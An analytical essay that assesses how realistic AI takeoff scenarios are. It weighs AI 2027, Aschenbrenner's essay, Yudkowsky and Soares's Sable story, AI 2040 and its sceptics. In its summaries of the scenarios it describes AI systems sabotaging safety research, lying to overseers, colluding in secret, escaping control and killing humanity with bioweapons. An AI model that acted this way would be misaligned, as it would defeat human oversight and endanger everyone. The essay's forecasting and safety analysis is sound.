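# How realistic are AI takeoff scenarios? Judging rapid AI progress in forecasts and fiction

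## What a takeoff scenario is, and the ones in dispute

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to ability far beyond it. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so people argue about it largely through takeoff scenarios: concrete stories, usually with dates, of how it might unfold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best known, a month-by-month account in which AI takes over AI research and within a year outclasses every human expert. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of a podcast interview with its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Other takeoff scenarios are essays, book chapters or policy plans in narrative form, and people disagree about how realistic they are partly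 because readers mistake one kind for another.

### The vocabulary

Writers define the start and end of a takeoff differently. The start is often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The end is usually superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. If a company's AI matches its best programmers in March and outdoes all human experts at everything by December, the takeoff has lasted nine months. That counts as fast, which here means anything from months to a few years. Some people also use "takeoff" to mean the moment it begins. When Kokotajlo gave a median estimate in July 2026 of takeoff by the end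 of 2028, he meant the full automation of AI research, not superintelligence.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. For example, a model might halve the time its makers need to design a successor, and the successor might halve it again. A takeoff could in principle happen without this feedback, for instance if human researchers did all the design work and their company bought a hundred times more chips.

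In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill going into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, the numerator grows with the AI's ability, and the process accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. Most scenarios of the 2020s are moderate by this definition. They add real trends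 in computing power, invented companies, and governments that react.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, as in "a 30% chance that AI writes all the code at a leading company by the end of 2028". A scenario describes a sequence of events and may or may not include probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels published several AI scenarios that cannot all come true. In one, "The Plateau", a shortage of training data limits progress, and smaller, cheaper models spread instead.

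When forecasters give a date, they often summarize probabilities spread over many years by reporting the mode or the median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 9% in 2029, 6% in 2030, and 48% in later years or never, the mode is 2027. The median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

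Several newspapers made the change in the forecasts behind AI 2027 look larger than it was by comparing the old mode, or most likely year, with newer medians or model outputs. When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, and the median of a co-author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, was 2031, but the story kept its dates. These figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. By AGI the two forecasters mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than RAND's. In January 2026 their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, also emphasized the later dates in *The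 AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he called the scenario "a work of fiction". He had a point about the direction, since Kokotajlo's median slipped by roughly two and a half years in nine months. But at publication the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, and did not think AGI more likely than not by then.

A scenario is plausible if it is coherent and nothing known rules it out. Its probability is the chance that it happens, which can be tiny even when the scenario is plausible. For example, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is possible but almost certain not to come up. Plausibility can still be enough for some purposes. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way, to find situations that are "plausible, consequential,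 and demanding of preparation". Planners can learn what to prepare for this way without learning how likely it is.

### The stories

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on making AI much smarter than people follow human intentions, until the company fired him in April 2024. In June he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlights its central claim, that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Aschenbrenner bases this on the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the step from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. In his scenario, huge numbers of these automated researchers then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters, the US government steps in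 with a national project, and the democracies have to keep ahead of China. The essay combines a forecast with a call to action, and has hardly any scenes and no characters. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, which gives him a financial stake in the forecast.

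AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It describes the speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress goes with AI help than without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a week of work yields as much progress as a week and a half without AI help. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March its successor, Agent-3, codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The multiplier still reaches only 4, because experiments take computing time and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. By September the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and the multiplier is about 50. These multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms, which makes up about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes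 from growth in computing power, so June's multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

Agent-4 has also developed its own aims, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work. A memo leaks, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model, with DeepCent two months behind. The story splits at this decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, and robot factories spread through special economic zones in the US and China. The American and Chinese AIs secretly strike a deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to a weaker model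 whose reasoning people can read, then builds more capable ones. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. It obeys its owners, and poverty and most disease recede, but a very small group of people controls the AIs.

The team says its goal is "predictive accuracy." In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland later said there had been no good scenarios that played events all the way through. The team wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that "much of this is guesswork". Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extend trend lines; after that, AI's effect on its own development makes everything harder to predict. The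 takeoff lasts about a year, which is roughly their median guess, but they find it plausible that events run up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story therefore combines the most likely start with a roughly median speed, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The team recommends neither ending. It wrote the race ending as the more plausible continuation, and the slowdown as the most likely way for people to keep control from the same starting point.

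The Sable story takes up the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sable is a new model at an invented company, Galvanic. During a long run on hard mathematical problems, it reasons in a form its makers cannot read and works out how to protect aims they never meant it to have. After its release, copies slip out of the company's control, gather money and computing power, and get people to work for them. An engineered disease then causes cancers on a vast scale. Desperate for treatments and short of workers, the survivors hand ever more computing power and physical work to AI. Sable makes itself far more intelligent, and humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, saying they can foresee the end but not the path, much as a novice can be sure of losing to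 a chess champion without knowing the moves. They argue for that end in the rest of the book, so whether they are right does not depend on how far-fetched the disease seems or how frightening the story is.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled "Plan A", is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the US and China agree on what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown". The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, and in the middle of the decade they hold it at the level of the best human experts. By then AI does most of the work. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, and everyone receives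 a dividend. Vast numbers of AI systems research how to make their successors trustworthy. Around 2040, people give AI a final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on both of the group's scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by cheating. The authors themselves say governments will probably not do this. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it goes ahead. But the plan does rely on predictions that China will find the deal attractive, that inspectors will find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade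 to become dangerous. If any of these is wrong, the case for the plan is weaker.

### What the stories rest on

Five claims about AI recur in these stories: that it can automate AI research, break into computer systems, help to make biological weapons, persuade people, and make the economy grow at unprecedented rates. Research automation matters most, because the near dates depend on it. Without it, the schedule in AI 2027 fails and AI 2040 has nothing urgent to prevent. In AI 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2, each slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons in late 2025. In July 2027, shortly before a new model's public release, outside testers get it to guide amateurs towards such a weapon. In the race ending, the AI uses biological weapons against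 humanity. It already controls the robots and the governments by then, so the ending does not strictly need a disease, but Sable's story depends on one far more.

The AI Futures Project assumes less persuasive ability than readers often think. Agent-5 does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and the project thinks the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. The project makes a strong assumption about growth, with a robot economy that doubles in about a year, while the present world economy takes about twenty.

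A reader can test any step in such a story by asking whether it is possible, how likely it is given the steps before, how fast it would happen, and how people would respond. The second question matters because probabilities multiply. If each of four steps is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 41% chance.

AI 2027, for example, shows how China could steal Agent-2. An insider's credentials open about 25 servers, each leaks about 4% of the model, and the active part of the operation takes under two hours. The theft's likelihood depends on earlier steps, above all on OpenBrain's security still being too weak to stop a hostile state. Speed matters because DeepCent must get the stolen model working before OpenBrain moves on to a newer one. In response, the White House tightens security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks fail. With a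 different response, China might never catch up, and the committee would not be deciding Agent-4's fate with a rival two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so the difference between extinction and survival is two members changing sides.

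## The case that a rapid takeoff is realistic

People who expect a fast takeoff differ over dates and details, but most of them reason from the same five premises:

1. AI capabilities keep improving along the trends of recent years.
2. AI companies automate coding, and then AI research, earlier than most other work, because it is digital and comparatively easy to check.
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress.
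4. Competition between companies and between countries discourages anyone from delaying.
5. The resulting systems can act in the world as well as answer questions.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for a fast takeoff. Competition matters because without it companies could stop halfway, and the ability to act matters because a superintelligence that could only give advice would change much less. None of the five premises implies that AI will turn against people. That conclusion needs a further argument about what goals AI systems will have.

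### What the premises rest on

The claim that trends continue has the most data behind it. Aschenbrenner's essay estimates that AI gains roughly half an order of magnitude a year from more computing power and another half from better algorithms, plus gains from turning chatbots into agents that use tools. The AI Futures Project relies more on the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which records or estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person and then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months, according to Inference Magazine's review of AI 2027. When Lifland discussed the measure on AXRP, in an episode published in August 2026, it was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two a year earlier. That is a doubling roughly every four months.

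Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven forecasting record, mostly on geopolitical questions) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

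Extending the trend requires judgement. Lifland expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. An AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Growth would therefore have to speed up at some point, but the timing is uncertain. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 50 months, or about four years. If each takes 1% less, it becomes infinite in about 42 years. Lifland told AXRP that the original forecast used 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and that some dependence on intuition is unavoidable for now. People also disagree widely about how long an AI's horizon must be before it can replace a company's programmers.

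The case for early automation is stronger for coding than for research. AI companies have plenty of code to train on, and a computer can check much of a model's work by running tests. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into carrying out experiments, which is largely coding, and choosing and interpreting them, which takes judgement. They expect AI to master the coding sooner, and point out that existing models already help more with it. No quick test can show whether a research idea will matter to the field, though a company could train models on substitutes, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs. Relying on their own judgement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 15% chance that the first AI to outdo the best coders also matches the best researchers, a 55% chance that it lacks skills which new training exercises could teach, and a 30% chance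 that closing the gap takes a scientific advance.

The usual objection to the speedup is that research requires experiments, which need computing power. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that better researchers get more out of the same chips. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander expects such modest gains to compound. To turn this into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone would need for each step towards superintelligence, then shortened those estimates to account for the help they expected from AI. For the last step, their median was 95 years of unaided human work, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to a million years. With an interval that wide, the one-year takeoff depends heavily on intuition, as they acknowledge.

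Since November 2026 there has been direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, which had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably now the main reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the published report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot check that part. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the finding as their main reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even their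 most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. The claim that AI speeds up AI research is therefore much better supported by data than it was when AI 2027 came out, but estimates of how far this speedup will lead to further speedups still depend on modelling.

The premise about competition rests on strategic reasoning. Alexander compares superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons. A country about to get a decisive weapon has a reason to use it early, and its rival has a reason to do something drastic before then. The AI Futures Project also tried for some time to write an ending in which people stop for longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This is weak evidence, because it depends on what a few writers could imagine. The group later wrote AI 2040 around a slowdown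 lasting years, though as a plan that governments will probably not adopt. Inference Magazine disputes the premise, arguing that great powers try to preserve a stable balance and would find a sudden decisive lead frightening.

The favourite precedent for AI quickly gaining the ability to act in the world is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the original request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Proponents argue that if 1940s officials could do that in three years, superintelligences with ample money and government support could convert factories to making robots in one year. Alexander reports this argument but admits he is sceptical of it. People who expect a slower takeoff object most strongly to this part of the case, citing building times, permits and supply chains.

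### How the team wrote AI 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, joined in the middle of the year. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story forwards, period by period, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they wanted to see what success might look like and because a single ending might have made them seem too certain.

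Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander thinks they turn it from a "cool story" into a contribution to a debate, but not all of them shaped the plot. The team did most of the work on computing power early and used the numbers in the scenario. The goals supplement began as a list of guesses about what a misaligned AI might want, and the story uses the most likely one, which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the events to 2028 or halving their speed would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these two mainly explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones. Its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months after the date in the race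 ending.

One of the late forecasts, the timelines model, was also wrong to assume that doubling the speed of research always doubles the speed of progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this was one reason AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did.

The writers also had to decide how to treat unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Lifland, who gave the 3% example, thinks the team should have included more surprises. The team also left out shocks that would delay AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this with a stock-market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread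 public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made of likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%. This is partly why the writers' median dates were later than those in the story.

Because takeoff forecasts depend so much on judgement, the forecaster's record matters. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted models that reason step by step in writing, American restrictions on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of its misses, including that the export restrictions came in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that an expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The forecast was still unusually good, but it is a single document about years in which people did nearly all the AI research. It is therefore better evidence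 of Kokotajlo's skill at reading trends than of what happens once AI takes over that research.

### Why they tell it as a story

AI 2027 specifies an order of events, a speed and a set of decisions, which makes it easier to argue with than a vague claim that AI may soon transform the world. A reader who finds the ending absurd can go back month by month to find where the story stops being believable. Alexander hoped it would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or "get people talking specifics about why they disagree". The team offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited sceptics to bet. One sceptic, Diego Basch, bet $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

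Several critics name the step they reject. Inference Magazine agrees that AI companies are on track to automate coding sometime between 2027 and 2035. Its reviewer does not accept that this would make AI research five times faster, and suggests somewhere between 20% faster and three times as fast, because the companies are limited more by computing power for experiments than by the number of people writing code. Measurements inside an AI company could settle this disagreement. The post *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the story item by item. It calls the scenario one of the most realistic its author has read, but considers even the 50% speedup in early 2026 too fast.

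Other objections concern the plot's logic. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which must know how its makers detect misbehaviour, does nothing to protect itself when they catch it. Kokotajlo had thought of this before publication but kept the scene because Agent-4 might be superb at AI research and much worse at company politics, or the committee might act before it could react. So the method can expose weaknesses in a plot even when the writers decide to keep them.

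Writing a forecast as a scenario works better for finding its faults than for showing that it is likely. A reader may find no step that is clearly wrong and still have small doubts about thirty of them. Lifland's second reason for the format is that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish reading it. That helps a forecast reach a wide audience but has no bearing on whether it is right.

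### Foreseeing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on most of this detail. They argue that because companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, they cannot choose the systems' aims precisely. They also argue that a superintelligence with even slightly alien aims would have uses for the energy and matter that people live on, and would win any conflict over them. The chess comparison supports the last claim. Anyone who could predict a champion's moves would play as well as the champion, but even a novice can predict that the champion will win. Similarly, a physicist does not need to trace individual molecules to know that an ice cube will melt in hot water. If this is right, we cannot conclude that a superintelligence would lose just because we cannot say how it would win.

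Chess ratings let us calculate a player's expected score against an opponent without looking at any moves. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Magnus Carlsen has been rated about 2850 and the program Stockfish about 3550. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of players, but with a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

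Greater numbers might not help the weaker side either. AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that it would win 100 games before losing one to all the world's grandmasters, even if they conferred and played one move a day. The author would bet their life savings on this, though nobody has run the match. The stronger side can also win despite blind spots. *generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess engine that evaluated a drawn position as a win and corrected this only as it went through the moves. Engines with this weakness still easily beat every human player. An AI could likewise be worse than people at some tasks and win overall, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on those tasks.

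The analogy is weaker in other respects. Elo predictions work because the players have long records at the same game, but no AI has a record of contests with governments. Chess also starts with equal forces, whereas an AI would begin without factories, soldiers or legal standing. A good club player has a real chance against a champion who starts without a queen. In AI 2027 the AIs deal with their disadvantage by not acting against people until they run enough of the economy to survive alone. Sceptics dispute whether superior intelligence can make up for such a handicap in a world much messier than a chessboard.

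In chess, the rules also make the two players opponents. Whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent depends on the claims about training and aims, and a chess engine's strength has no bearing on those. People could avoid the contest by not building a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. The analogy therefore supports only the claim that people should expect to lose if they face a vastly more capable opponent. It would hold equally well if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, so it is not evidence about when that will happen.

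This helps to explain how Max Harms, a member of their institute, could admire AI 2027 while doubting much of it. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he called it "a really impressive scenario/forecast" but doubted that one American company would be clearly ahead, that companies would keep their best models to themselves, and that humanoid robots would matter so much. Changing these details would alter the plot of AI 2027 but not affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

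### Christiano's position in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Paul Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without a slowdown. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies go at full speed without precautions. In 2018 he had argued for a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky expected. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and previously led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

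Paul Christiano's argument starts from the same premises as AI 2027. In passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour going into AI research. His route to a takeover is shorter, though. As *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises it, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of that company and spreads copies of itself outside. Billions of copies take control of internet-dependent infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. This doesn't require a robot economy first, so the slow work of building factories is less of an obstacle than it is in AI 2027. It does require AI trained inside a data centre to cope with the world outside,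 which Christiano thinks is possible.

Christiano also describes a specific way competition could undermine a pause. AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models and methods. If a company built something dangerous and then held it back, China could steal it and continue the work, so stopping in the middle of an intelligence explosion might achieve little. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms before that point, until they can protect their models and methods. Christiano also thinks there is no reliable way to control a superintelligence, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of working.

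These probabilities are the judgement of one unusually well-informed person, who stresses that the timing is very uncertain. A one in three chance also means that superintelligence within the year is unlikely. Others who take the argument seriously give different odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about 20%. Both agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that the world needs a plan in either case.

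## The case that institutions and the physical world will slow it down

Many people who doubt the takeoff scenarios still expect AI to become extremely capable. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim in the case for imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale, so a critic can accept the direction but reject the pace. Some critics doubt the pace because people and organisations are slow to change how they work, others because building factories and running experiments takes time however clever the planner is. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects instead that the scenarios leave out what everyone else would be doing while the leading AI grows.

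### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, by coincidence two weeks after AI 2027. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Both transformed society, but over decades and through the decisions of the people who used them.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages, which Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate with programming. Researchers develop large language models, a company builds a code editor around one, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually software becomes so easy to produce that everyone can have custom programs. The legal review journal Jotwell gives a three-step example: creating a new model, building a legal research tool on it, and convincing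 law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers. Better AI directly speeds up the first step but does much less for the last, because a firm still has to learn when the tool is wrong, settle who is liable for its mistakes and change how it charges clients.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Many limits on its power therefore lie outside the AI, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. The drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious, but better engineering ideas would not fix the problem.

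This view could be right even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. Benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence for or against their view, and data on use are better. When they wrote the guide, nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users had been using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That barrier was mostly inconvenience, and a product change removed it, but barriers in law or in how organisations work are harder to remove.

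In 2026 the two co-authored a paper on AI agents, which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability is lagging (as described by the Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to hand a job to an agent, because if it gets 95% of its tasks right but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong, someone has to check them all.

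Narayanan also responded in 2026 to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its own work AI now does. He argued that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. Even automating a whole process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He used programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need software engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects that in other jobs, too, AI will do everything people can specify as a task, and people will do the essential work in between. He also argued that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and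 their ideas converge.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck, because people who remain involved at enough points can keep control. He concedes that this could break down with "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI builds its successors without people, and he thinks regulating that would be better than limiting computing power. The 2025 guide similarly acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

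That is a large concession, because the takeoff in AI 2027 happens almost entirely inside one company. OpenBrain is the main user of its own best models, so it doesn't have to wait for law firms or hospitals to adopt them. Adoption elsewhere in the story is slow. Personal assistants struggle to find regular users in 2025, and bureaucracy holds up the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026. METR's finding about Anthropic also suggests that automation is already speeding up progress in at least one place. Slow adoption therefore gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence could appear in a data centre.

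It gives much better reasons to doubt what happens next. Agent-5 becomes powerful because, within months, officials come to trust it and let it run things. Governments have rarely adopted anything that quickly. In the story, they do so because they fear falling behind China, a plausible motive but one they could resist. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they want people to use exactly these decisions about adoption to keep AI in check. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and without a scientific breakthrough. They treat that as a separate argument, so a reader can accept their economic argument and still worry about safety.

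### How fast a machine industry could grow

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans. But in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks their writers imagine that a superintelligence could manipulate the physical world the way a hacker manipulates a computer. He argues that it would have to move enormous amounts of material around the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. He also rejects the comparison with chess, because a chess player does not have to mine, manufacture and ship the pieces.

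Kaveh's main example is the race ending of AI 2027. In it, Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs, attacks once its construction has expanded so far that people are in the way. By then it has spent about three months covering "the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels".

A rough calculation shows how much growth this requires. Suppose Consensus-1 covers a million square kilometres, about a third of North America's Great Plains, with panels in three months. A square metre of panel produces roughly 200 watts in full sun, so this would take 200 terawatts of panels, or 800 terawatts a year. The world's factories can now make about one terawatt a year, so output would have to grow 800-fold, which is between nine and ten doublings. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, about 27 months before the spring of 2030, so output would have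 to double every 2.8 months. If it doubled once a year, the scenario's own rough figure for its robot economy, it would not reach that level until 2037. Covering a tenth as much land would still require a doubling about every four months.

The usual reply is that American industry expanded very quickly during the war, and Willow Run was only one factory in that expansion. American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling once a year on average and roughly every eight months in the first two years. Superintelligent planners directing robots that work day and night should be able to expand production even faster.

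The precedent makes a one-year doubling look reasonable and an eight-month doubling possible, but it does not support three months. Much of the wartime growth came from converting existing factories, as when carmakers switched from cars to aircraft and tanks. A country can do that only once, and then it has to build new factories.

Faster rates may still be possible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. If that is right, physics does not rule out the schedule in AI 2027. But Binder assumes abundant robots, which Consensus-1's predecessors have to build first. Others point out that a fruit fly population can double in days, which proves that physical things can copy themselves quickly, but Epoch AI considers this weak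 evidence about machines.

How fast a robot industry could grow depends heavily on the delay between making equipment and getting it to work. Suppose the industry can make as much equipment in a month as it already has. If new equipment started work immediately, the industry would double in about three weeks. If every new plant took six months to build and start up, doubling would take nearly three months, and with a delay of a year it would take four and a half. (The growth rate *g* solves *g* = *a*e^(−*gL*), where *a* is yearly output as a multiple of existing equipment and *L* is the delay in years.) With the one-year delay, making the industry twice as productive would cut the doubling time only to about three and a half months. So intelligence would help most if it could shorten the delays themselves, for example by designing factories that robots can assemble from standard parts, though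 it could do less about delays caused by distance, such as that between a mine and a smelter.

New technologies also need experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are good, the chance of testing a good one is β + (1 − β)*r*. Suppose one idea in ten is good. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 then succeeds in 19% of tests, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91%. The superintelligence therefore makes discoveries almost five times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two β values, however rare good ideas are. If a test takes 100 days, even the superintelligence needs about 110 days per discovery on average.

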